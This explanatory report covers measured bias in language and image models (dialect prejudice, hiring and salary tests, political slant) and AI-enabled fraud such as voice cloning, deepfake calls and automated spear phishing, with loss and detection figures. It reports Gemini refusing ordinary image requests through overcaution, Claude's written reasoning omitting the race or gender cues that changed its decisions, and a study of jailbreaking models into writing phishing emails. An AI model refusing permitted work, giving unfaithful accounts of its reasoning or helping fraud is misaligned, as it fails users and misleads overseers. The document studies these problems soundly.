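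When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive descriptions. The researchers also compared GPT-3.5, which was trained on human preferences, with GPT-3, which was not. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the words the models openly associated with African Americans scored 0.22 for GPT-3 and 1.05 for GPT-3.5. The words they associated with the dialect scored close to −1.1 for both. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, but it fits the idea that such training mainly reduces openly expressed prejudice.

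These models are now obsolete, and real courts do not decide murder cases from a tweet. A newer test, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), covers six open-weight models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. All six tended to continue a text in standard English even when it began in African American English. After the line "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". This matters to speakers of the dialect who want help writing a message in their own voice. The test does not show whether the newer models would also suggest worse jobs.

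### Worse answers for some users

Haq and Saldías describe an earlier study in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3 model answered multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. All three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with weaker English, less education or a home outside the United States. They also declined to answer more often and were more likely to be patronising.

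People rarely tell a chatbot their identity, so Haq and Saldías compared the effects of stating an identity and writing in a dialect. They collected over 24,000 responses from two small open-weight models on race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be a Black man. When the instruction was in African American English or Singaporean English, refusals fell almost to zero and the answers were slightly closer to a reference text from Wikipedia, but they were more negative about sensitive subjects.

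The researchers wrote the dialect prompts with help from a language model, and real speakers may write quite differently. The result still suggests that safety training can make models respond more to particular words, such as "Black", than to the request. A user who mentions their race for a good reason, such as when asking about skin or sickle cell disease, could get less help.

Differences between languages affect many more people. In OpenAI's own tests from August 2025, GPT-5 answered about 91% of exam-style questions correctly in Spanish and about 81% in Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa. Its error rate was about twice as high in Yoruba. The difference may be larger in daily use, because a chatbot that searches the web will also find fewer good pages in Yoruba.

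### Hiring tests

In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues also had ChatGPT invent 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The women in these CVs were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. ChatGPT then scored the CVs out of 100, and older applicants did better. Young women scored higher than young men, but age raised men's scores more than women's, so older men got the highest scores. This extra benefit for men was small, at about 0.04 points per year of age, or a little over one point across 30 years.

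For 6,007 real job advertisements, Gao and colleagues made pairs of applicants who differed only in their names, and asked 14 models to answer "yes" or "no" to giving each applicant a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of Black and White names. GPT-3.5, from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In the rest, it chose only the White applicant 953 times and only the Black applicant 443 times. This difference of 510 pairs made the interview rate 2.12 percentage points higher for White applicants.

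None of the later models significantly favoured White names, and nine of the 13 favoured Black names. The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, in a small Llama model. Results for gender followed a similar pattern. The table shows the gaps for five models, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model favoured White names or men.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
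|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023, and the gaps near zero are statistically indistinguishable from no bias. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant bias on either measure. This is encouraging, though the test gave the model very little input.

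Realistic details in a prompt can bring bias back. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first tested models with simple prompts that told them not to discriminate, and found little bias. They then kept those instructions and added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The racial gap in Mistral Small grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points, and the largest gap across the main tests was 12. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

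A 12-point gap could matter a great deal to an applicant. If a model recommended 50% of one group and 38% of the other, the ratio of the two rates would be 0.76, below the four-fifths line, but with rates of 90% and 78% it would be 0.87, above the line.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. None of its written reasoning mentioned race or gender. Removing names would not be enough to prevent the bias, because the models also favoured applicants with links to Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions.

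Adjusting the models' internal activity worked better. The researchers found patterns in this activity that differed between Black and White applicants, or between women and men, and shifted each pattern to a neutral midpoint while the model read a CV. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, usually below 1, though some models became slightly less accurate on general knowledge questions. An employer can do this only with a model whose internal workings it can access, so customers who use a closed model depend on its developer to do it.

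### Why the direction of bias changes

Some models favour women at one task and men at another. GPT-4o mini favoured women in the interview test, but it favoured men when estimating salaries. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked it and four other models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs. Each CV came in 12 versions, for men and women from six ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. All five models gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o mini in the role of an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

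Part of that gap came from wording. The male CVs used words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women this way. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in some tests. Where they could detect this effect, it accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap. An applicant's choice of adjectives can therefore cost her money even if her name doesn't affect the estimate.

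The bias may change direction because two influences compete. Pre-training teaches a model associations from human writing, including lower pay for women, while post-training teaches it not to disadvantage women or minorities. Post-training may have the stronger effect on an interview decision with a Black or female name, because the prompt resembles a familiar discrimination test. A salary estimate looks more like a question about the market, so the associations from pre-training may be stronger there. Dialect may escape the correction because it, too, looks less like a discrimination test. Nobody has shown that this happens inside the models, and Karvonen and Marks ruled out one simple version of the idea. When they removed the language about diversity from a company's description, the bias stayed about the same.

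Small changes in format also affect the results. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, asking leading models to reason before they answered removed the bias, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which tested models in a Japanese setting, cites a study of 22 models and 70 professions that found a preference for women in nearly all of them. It contrasts this with a result in the other direction and suggests that task framing and gendered wording in job descriptions may explain the difference.

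Some reported biases may also be due to chance, because a researcher who tests many models, groups and prompts will find a few gaps by luck. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who published their plan in advance and tested names in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Whether the model rated applicants or ranked them mattered about as much as the applicants' names. An employer therefore learns little from a general claim that a model is fair, and needs a test with its own prompts, job descriptions and kind of decision.

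### Images

Early image generators exaggerated stereotypes. In 2023, Bloomberg journalists made thousands of pictures of workers with Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight generator. Only about 3% of the pictures of judges showed women, although women made up 34% of American judges. About 70% of the pictures of fast-food workers showed people with darker skin, although about 70% of fast-food workers in the United States were White.

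Developers had already begun to correct for this. In 2022 OpenAI changed its image generator DALL-E 2 to show more varied people when a request did not specify race or gender. Users soon found signs that the system was quietly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to their requests. This correction is easy to make because it needs no retraining, but it works badly if it is also applied to requests where variety is inappropriate.

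In February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and got Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Gemini also produced historically wrong pictures of America's founders and refused some requests for pictures of White people. On 22 February, within weeks of introducing the feature, Google stopped Gemini from making images of people. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had become far more cautious than intended. It began to restore the feature that August, starting with paying users.

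Stereotypes can persist in newer, more capable image generators, even those from Google, which overcorrected in 2024. In December 2025, *The Guardian* repeatedly asked the company's Nano Banana Pro for a picture of a volunteer helping children in Africa. All but two results showed a White woman surrounded by Black children, often in front of grass-roofed huts. The test used one prompt, on a subject where charity photographs have long followed the same pattern, so it cannot show how common stereotypes are in the generator's other images.

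### Political slant

Chatbots can also treat political views unequally. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. The study measured how slanted the answers looked to readers, and an accurate answer can look slanted if one party disputes the facts. Multiple-choice political quizzes force a model to pick a side it might not take in an ordinary conversation.

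In November 2025, Anthropic ran a form of paired test that asked models for the same kind of help from opposing sides, such as an essay for a policy and one against it. Claude then compared the quality of the responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the sides evenly in 97% of pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. The small differences between the top scores mean little, since Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the judge. Equal help is also only one kind of neutrality. If the evidence strongly favours one side, two equally persuasive essays may mislead readers. Training data can also slant outputs, as with the state media described in an earlier section.

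### What would a fair output be?

People disagree about bias partly because they disagree about what a system should do when groups are already unequal. In that case, it cannot both treat equally qualified people alike and select the groups at equal rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and past differences in training mean that 60 of the men and 40 of the women meet its requirements. A perfectly accurate screening tool would select 60 men and 40 women, so the women's selection rate would be 0.67 times the men's. To select 50 of each, it would have to turn down ten qualified men and accept ten unqualified women.

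Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, express the choice in a general form. A system is fair, on their definition, if people who are alike in what ought to matter have the same chances of benefit or harm, whatever group they belong to:

*F*(*b* | *s*, *d*) = *F*(*b* | *s*′, *d*)

Here *F* is the distribution of the benefit or harm *b*, *d* stands for the factors that ought to matter, and *s* and *s*′ are group characteristics that ought not to. The dispute is mostly about what belongs in *d*. Years of experience seem relevant to a job, but some people have fewer because earlier employers turned them away or because they cared for children. The formula does not settle whether to count experience, but a tester who uses it has to state that choice openly.

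Images raise a further difficulty, because one picture cannot represent a population. A generator that matched American statistics would show a woman in about a third of its pictures of judges. One that aimed for equality would show a woman in half, and one that always drew the most typical judge would never show a woman. Someone who wants a realistic scene and someone making a poster for a girls' school could reasonably prefer different results. A picture of a Nazi-era soldier, however, should match the historical record.

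US law is also changing. Under the "disparate impact" provisions of federal employment law, a rule can be unlawful if it disproportionately shuts out one group without a good job-related reason, even when nobody intended to discriminate. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) called the current federal interpretation of those provisions unconstitutional. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has since approved a rule to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The provisions remain in the statute. Employers can still calculate the four-fifths ratio, which is a useful warning sign whatever its official status.

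ChatGPT's CVs portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men, although the census shows no such age gap. This result looks unfair whether fairness means describing the real workforce accurately or treating the two groups alike.

### From tests to real decisions

None of the hiring tests followed a real applicant. Employers may use other models, other prompts and human reviewers, any of which could reduce or increase the bias. Human recruiters can be biased too. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites research on a real recruitment platform where recruiters sent 4% to 19% fewer messages to people from immigrant and minority backgrounds. A model with no measurable gap could therefore be an improvement on human recruiters.

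A human reviewer may not correct the model's bias. In 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose applicants to interview, sometimes with suggestions from a simulated AI system. Without suggestions, or with neutral ones, participants chose White and non-White applicants at similar rates. When the suggestions strongly favoured one race, participants followed them about 90% of the time. The jobs were not real, and the simulated system was far more biased than most of the tests above found actual models to be. But the result fits the automation bias described in an earlier section.

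The most prominent legal case concerns Workday, whose software many large companies use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its screening discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims, which lets the case continue but does not establish that the software discriminated. The case may also be weak evidence about chatbots, since companies were screening applications with older kinds of software long before generative AI.

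Employers' records would be better evidence than any of these tests if they showed which applicants the software recommended, whom the employer then interviewed and how qualified each applicant was. Without data on qualifications, a difference in selection rates could reflect bias, a difference between the applicants or both.

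## How do criminals use cloned voices, fake video and written messages to steal money?

Fraudsters impersonated bosses, relatives and banks long before generative AI. They typically choose a target, research them and contact them under a false identity. They then overcome the target's doubts, get a payment and move the money out of reach. Generative AI mainly makes the steps before the payment cheaper. Criminals still need bank accounts to receive the money and people to move it on.

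### What each technique adds

A fraudster can clone a voice from a short recording, often taken from an interview or a social media video. The software can then read any text aloud in a similar voice, or convert the fraudster's speech during a call. Without a clone, a fraudster posing as the target's boss has to be good at mimicry, or rely on a bad phone line or a target who barely knows the boss's voice. Even with a clone, the fraudster has to know what the boss would plausibly say.

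Face replacement puts one person's face on another person in a video. Some tools do this during a live call, so the fraudster can answer questions while appearing to be someone else. Playing a prepared video into the call is easier, but it works only if the target doesn't expect a conversation. People used to trust that asking to see someone would confirm who they were, and both methods weaken that check.

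Criminals can also use image tools to forge identity documents. Lenders that accept customers online often ask for a photo of an identity document and a short video of the applicant's face, and a criminal with a stolen identity can try to fake both. This reduces the need to recruit accomplices to apply in their own names. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a June 2024 written reply to a legislator, describes a gang suspected of using stolen identities and face-swapping software to apply for loans worth HK$200,000 (about US$26,000). Police arrested nine people in August 2023.

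Language models can look up a target's job, colleagues and interests, then write a fluent message in Danish or Korean for a fraudster who knows neither language. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) measured how long this work took by hand for four targets. It averaged 34 minutes per target, mostly for research. Their automated tool did it for about four cents per target. At those rates, 1,000 tailored emails would take a person more than 560 hours, but would cost about $40 with the tool, excluding the cost of the tool itself.

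### Arup's video call

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. He was suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024), but put his doubts aside. He joined a video call in which he saw what looked like the financial officer and other colleagues. The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* reports that within a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million).

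According to the Hong Kong government, police concluded that the fraudsters had made the video beforehand from public clips of the financial officer, and that the employee did not interact with it, although people often retell the case as a live conversation with deepfakes. The fake officer gave instructions and ended the meeting under a pretext, so the deepfake had to look convincing only for a short time and did not have to answer questions. The fraudsters then sent further payment instructions by instant message. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, adds that they also used email and one-to-one video calls to make the story more credible.

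Arup confirmed that it was the victim and, according to the law firm Stewarts, that fake voices and images were used. It is less clear how many people in the call were fake. The design magazine Dezeen reports that the video impersonated several employees, while Stewarts mentions only one deepfake. The police investigation was still open in June 2024.

The employee did not confirm an unusual order through a separate channel, which let the criminals steal the money without breaking into Arup's computers. He discovered the fraud when he later asked headquarters about the order, and asking before the first transfer would probably have prevented the loss. The demand for secrecy discouraged him from asking earlier. By the time police received a report on 29 January, all the money had gone, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). Arup declined to give details, so it is unclear whether a second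 person should have approved the transfers.

### Fideuram's €95 million

In September 2026, Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reported a larger case, in which fraudsters took €95 million ($108 million) from Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo. In February, Fideuram's chairman at the time, Paolo Molesini, had received a WhatsApp message, seemingly from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina, requesting urgent help with a transaction abroad.

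A phone call then appeared to confirm the request. Molesini thought he was hearing a lawyer he knew, a senior partner at an international firm, but the fraudsters had reportedly cloned the lawyer's voice. Emails that appeared to come from the law firm then gave details of the companies and accounts that were to receive the money, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), which relays the original report in the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*. Fideuram's finance director transferred the money on the chairman's instructions, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

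The same criminals were behind the message, the call and the emails, which looked like separate confirmations. Molesini could probably have exposed the fraud by ringing Messina or the lawyer on a number he already had. The finance director could have provided another check, but he relied on the chairman's word. Fideuram's internal controls detected the irregular transfers only after the money had left.

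That alarm still saved more than half of the money. A Chinese bank blocked over €40 million and returned it, and prosecutors traced another €13 million to a bank in Portugal. Reuters' sources said that about €53 million was recovered and about €36 million, which the criminals had converted into cryptocurrency, was still missing. That leaves €6 million unaccounted for. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* gives a loss of €39.5 million, so the true loss is probably between €36 million and €42 million.

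The evidence is weaker than in the Arup case. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment. The Italian reports largely repeat the *Corriere*'s account, so they add little independent confirmation. Molesini's resignation in March is public, but he cited personal reasons, and Reuters' sources say no Fideuram executive is under investigation. Prosecutors are investigating one foreign national, though Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) notes that the name may be false. The cloned voice is among the least certain details, because neither Reuters nor il Giornale cites a recording or technical analysis.

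Criminals may not need a cloned voice to steal on this scale. BusinessOnline's *Dopo i presidenti di Banca Intesa e Fideuram, altra 2 banche truffate* (2026) describes a manager at another bank who approved about €24 million in transfers in May 2026, after receiving emails that seemed to come from a colleague. This was slightly more than Arup lost through the fake video call. It is unclear whether the fraudsters also used a cloned voice. If they used only emails, their method is much older than generative AI.

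### Families and famous faces

Fraudsters use the same techniques on private individuals. In January 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, got a call from what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter, sobbing. A man said he had kidnapped the girl and demanded $1 million, then lowered the demand to $50,000. People near DeStefano called the police and reached her husband, who found that their daughter was safe, so she paid nothing. She later told a US Senate committee that the call was an AI scam. As far as is publicly known, nobody recorded it, so people can only infer that the voice was cloned. Older versions of this fraud used no cloning, and the caller relied on tears and panic to disguise the wrong voice.

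Urgent appeals also work on experienced businesspeople. In 2025 a caller who sounded like Italy's defence minister asked the businessman Massimo Moratti for money to free two hostages, who did not exist. Moratti sent nearly €1 million, and the authorities later recovered almost all of it.

Investment frauds use famous faces to reach many people at once. Jiang's *Deepfake video of Hong Kong finance chief Paul Chan* describes a faked television news clip in which the city's financial secretary appears to tell an interviewer about a rare investment opportunity. The South China Morning Post reports that another fake video later that month showed Hong Kong's leader, John Lee, promoting a plan with high returns. Such videos replace the invented endorsements in older frauds. They attract victims, but a person usually still has to persuade anyone who responds to deposit money.

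Wide circulation of such videos does not prove that they work. Between November 2023 and May 2024, Hong Kong police learned of 21 deepfake clips that impersonated officials or celebrities, but received no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result. Websites removed the clips at the police's request, which may have prevented losses. Some victims may also have been too embarrassed to report a loss.

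### How well does automated phishing work?

Experiments can compare AI-written messages with others sent under similar conditions, which crime reports can't do. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25. For the first group, an AI tool researched each person online, then wrote and sent a tailored email without human help. For the second, the researchers could correct the tool's work. The third group received an email written by human experts, and the control group received an ordinary phishing email.

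In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its security training. They compared generic phishing emails with emails tailored by small open-weight models. For 100 randomly chosen employees, a senior researcher tailored the emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

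For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers from two groups in California, with each person receiving one to three.

| Experiment | Type of email | People | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Ordinary phishing (control) | about 25 | 12% |
| | Written by experts | about 25 | 54% |
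| | Fully automated AI | about 25 | 54% |
| | AI with human corrections | about 25 | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic | 4,331 | 3.9% |
| | Tailored by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| | Tailored by a researcher | 100 | 24.2% |
| Heiding and Lermen | Written by AI, older volunteers | 108 | 11% |

The first experiment clearly shows that the automated emails beat the control. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same rates. The tie with the experts is less certain, because with groups this small the true rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, an invitation to apply for research work, while the AI tailored each message. The result therefore doesn't show that AI can match an expert who has researched each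 target.

In the German test, where the human author did research each target, the human's emails drew 2.4 times as many clicks as the AI's. At the study's rates, the human would need about 117 hours to write to 1,000 people and would get 242 clicks, while the AI would get 100 clicks for about $30. A criminal who needs only one employee's password would probably choose the AI.

The advantage of AI-tailored emails over generic ones is smaller than it first appears. Most of the generic emails went to employees the researchers had found nothing about online, who clicked less often. Among employees with public information, roughly 6% clicked on generic emails, so tailoring multiplied the click rate by about 1.7 rather than nearly three. The study may still understate the danger, because the university had warned its staff to expect phishing and the researchers deliberately used models that can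 run on private hardware, which were weaker than the leading commercial ones.

More information about a target did not make the AI's emails more effective. Employees with the most public information clicked on 6.3% of the tailored emails, compared with more than 12% for those with less. The models tended to turn a long profile into vaguer text, which may have made the emails less convincing. Employees with the most public information may also have been more cautious.

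The test on older people had no control group and no human-written emails, so it cannot show whether AI made the volunteers more likely to click. Their lower click rate also doesn't mean that older people are more careful than students, because the two experiments used different emails. Click rates vary greatly with the audience and the subject of the email. In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), which tested three ordinary phishing emails on 1,350 students before modern chatbots existed, 55% of the students clicked, with rates ranging from 42% to 78% depending on the email.

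A click is also only one step towards a theft, because the target still has to enter a password or send money. One volunteer who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, said his bank had recently saved him from losing money in a real scam by declining the transaction.

### Fraud centres

Industrial-scale fraud still depends on large numbers of people. Criminal groups in South-East Asia run guarded compounds where workers, many of them trafficked, contact strangers online. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that such groups might be forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out scams. In one common scheme, a worker feigns romantic interest, builds trust over weeks and then recommends a fake investment.

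Reuters journalists working alongside Heiding and Lermen documented cases of people whom gangs had abducted and forced to use chatbots to deceive targets. A chatbot lets a worker with poor English converse fluently with an American, and it can draft replies so that one worker can manage more conversations. Heiding and Lermen argue that models could keep up such conversations for days or weeks, but they tested only emails.

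Hong Kong police found a similar division of labour in October 2024, when they arrested 27 people over a romance fraud that had taken about US$46 million. Gang members posed as attractive women in messages to men, and used deepfakes when the men asked for video calls. The gang also had a training manual for its staff, which suggests that people rather than software ran the conversations.

Scam centres still need people to notice when a victim hesitates, change the story and arrange the payments. It is unclear how much AI increases the amount each worker steals, because most of the evidence comes from police raids and former workers, and these sources rarely include a centre's full accounts.

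## How much money does AI-enabled fraud take, and what stops it?

Nobody knows how much money criminals steal with the help of AI, partly because victims often cannot tell whether the criminals used it. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the first official American count, based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. People filed 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $20.877 billion. AI-related complaints made up 22,364 of the total (2.2%) and $893 million of the losses (4.3%).

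### What the FBI's figure measures

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it contains a reference to AI. This misses a victim who messaged a chatbot for weeks believing it was a person. It could include someone who put money into a fake "AI trading program" run by criminals who used no AI at all. Even when the criminals did use AI, the fraud might have worked with a script written by a person.

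AI-related complaints had an average loss of about $40,000, compared with $21,000 for all complaints. About two-thirds of this gap is because investment frauds, which cost victims far more than most other crimes, made up 19% of AI-related complaints and only 7% of all complaints. Among investment frauds alone, the average loss was about $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $118,500 for all complaints.

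| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family-emergency scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Fake jobs | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
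| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The year's figure for business email compromise, $30 million, almost certainly understates the use of AI. In these scams, criminals typically pose as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment, and the employee who receives the email cannot tell whether a model wrote it. The total is only slightly more than Arup lost in its 2024 deepfake case.

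### Larger estimates

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) avoids one weakness of the FBI's data by surveying a representative sample of 5,173 American adults. Of these, 472 said that they or someone in their household had lost money to a scam in 2025. They said 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. This is well above the FBI's 2.2%, probably in part because Gallup asked every victim about AI, while the FBI's figure depends on victims bringing it up. Gallup acknowledges that the answers are still victims' guesses.

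Gallup estimates the total loss at $68 billion, with a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion. The interval is wide because a few very large losses strongly affect the average. Taking 12% of $68 billion would give about $8 billion for AI scams, but this assumes that scams with AI cost the same on average as scams without it, which the survey doesn't show.

Only 13% of the scams reached the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement, so the FBI's totals miss a great deal. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) tries to correct for this and puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's total for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's. The estimate therefore seems to account for victims who never file a complaint, but not for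 those who file one without realising that AI was involved.

Official figures from other countries don't separate out AI-enabled fraud either. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre reported combined scam losses of A$2.03 billion for 2024, about 26% less than in 2023. Reported losses can therefore fall even while voice cloning and chatbots improve.

### Where the $40 billion comes from

In 2024, Deloitte projected that AI fraud would cost the United States $40 billion a year by 2027, a figure that articles about deepfakes often repeat. Its analysts scored each of the 26 types of crime in the FBI's data for how much generative AI might help the criminals. They then assumed growth rates for each type under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios, based on past trends and the opinions of the firm's own fraud specialists.

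Deloitte's projection starts from $12.3 billion in 2023. The FBI's total for all reported internet crime that year was $12.5 billion, so the starting figure must include a lot of fraud that didn't involve AI. The $40 billion is best read as a forecast of total fraud losses when criminals have generative AI. Deloitte does not state which scenario produces that figure, and its published growth rate of 32% a year would give only about $37 billion.

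So far, total losses have grown almost as fast as Deloitte projected. Growth of 32% a year from $12.3 billion in 2023 gives $21.4 billion for 2025, and the FBI counted $20.9 billion. But this is weak evidence that AI is responsible, because losses had already risen from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, before criminals could use ChatGPT.

Deloitte's forecast for AI-enabled email fraud looks much too high. It suggested that losses could reach $11.5 billion by 2027 in the aggressive scenario. Reported losses to business email compromise, with or without AI, rose only from $2.9 billion in 2023 to $3.0 billion in 2025.

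### Can people spot a fake?

In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 studies with 86,155 participants and found that people identified deepfakes correctly 55.5% of the time, or 62% for audio, where guessing would give 50%. Müller and Choong (2026) report these results in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* and add a large test of newer voices. In an online game, 1,768 people judged whether English clips were real, and about half of the clips were fake.

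The table compares this test with three others. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) used deepfake videos, and *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) used cloned voices, with a video playing at the same time. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed student volunteers silent videos of people speaking to a camera or an interviewer.

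| Test | Fakes identified | Real recordings identified |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, voices | 71% | 64% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, videos | 72% | 79% |
| *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy*, voices with a video playing | 71% | 78% |
| Shykula and colleagues, silent videos | 53% | 76% |

Participants had some ability to tell fake videos from real ones, though far too little to rely on when approving a payment. They caught 53% of the fakes, which Shykula and colleagues describe as near chance, but they called only 24% of the real videos fake. If they had been guessing at that rate, they would have caught only 24% of the fakes. The clips lasted five seconds, and sound might have helped.

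People's ability to detect fake voices shows a similar decline when the average is broken down. In Müller and Choong's test, listeners identified fake voices about as often overall as in a 2021 version of the game, but the newer collection still included many fakes made with older technology. Listeners caught only 61% of the fakes from commercially available services. They were also more suspicious of real voices, accepting 64% of genuine recordings, down from 73%.

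Fraud victims hear a caller claim to be a particular person, and they aren't checking whether the voice is fake. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which people judged a cloned voice to belong to the real speaker about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, participants were right about 60% of the time.

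People's confidence in their answers does little to help them spot fakes. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* felt equally sure about real and fake videos, although they made more mistakes on the fakes. There is also no good evidence that ordinary security training helps. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people judged scam-call recordings and were right only 37.5% of the time, and those who had attended security awareness programmes still got 60% of the clips wrong. The sample is tiny, but the result gives employers little reason to rely on staff to tell AI voices from real ones.

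### How well does detection software work?

Detection software looks for traces that editing or generation leaves in a file. Researchers often measure its performance by AUC, the chance that the detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real recording. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Many deepfake detectors have an AUC close to 1 on the datasets researchers built to test them, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead tested detectors on material that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. On this material, the AUC of freely available detectors fell by about half. One video detector dropped from 0.96 to 0.63, and one audio detector from 1.00 to 0.43. Adding music, as many deepfake makers do, made even retrained audio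 detectors miss far more fakes.

Commercial products did better, and the best ones correctly classified 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio. The audio figure may be too high, because Chandra and colleagues sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake. But people tend to submit recordings that are hard to judge, so the collection as a whole is probably harder to judge than typical deepfakes.

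Newer results are mixed. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, by Miyachi and Uys (2026) of BitMind, describes the company's deepfake detector, whose training data it keeps updating. The detector reached an AUC of 0.92 on the 2024 images and 0.82 on the videos, slightly better than the best earlier products. But when the company set it to flag no more than 1% of real videos, it caught only 24% of the fake ones. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) found a stronger result for Incode's product, which correctly classified 91% of a set of real-world political deepfakes and genuine items and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the genuine ones.

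New generators can undo progress in detection. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors on videos from seven recent generators. The best detector scored an AUC of 0.70, and one fell from 0.94 on an older collection to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The test shows that a detector can quickly become obsolete if nobody updates it. It does not show that a well-maintained commercial product would fail as badly, because all nine detectors had been trained on a collection of face-swapped videos from 2019.

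### Why a good detector can be wrong almost every time

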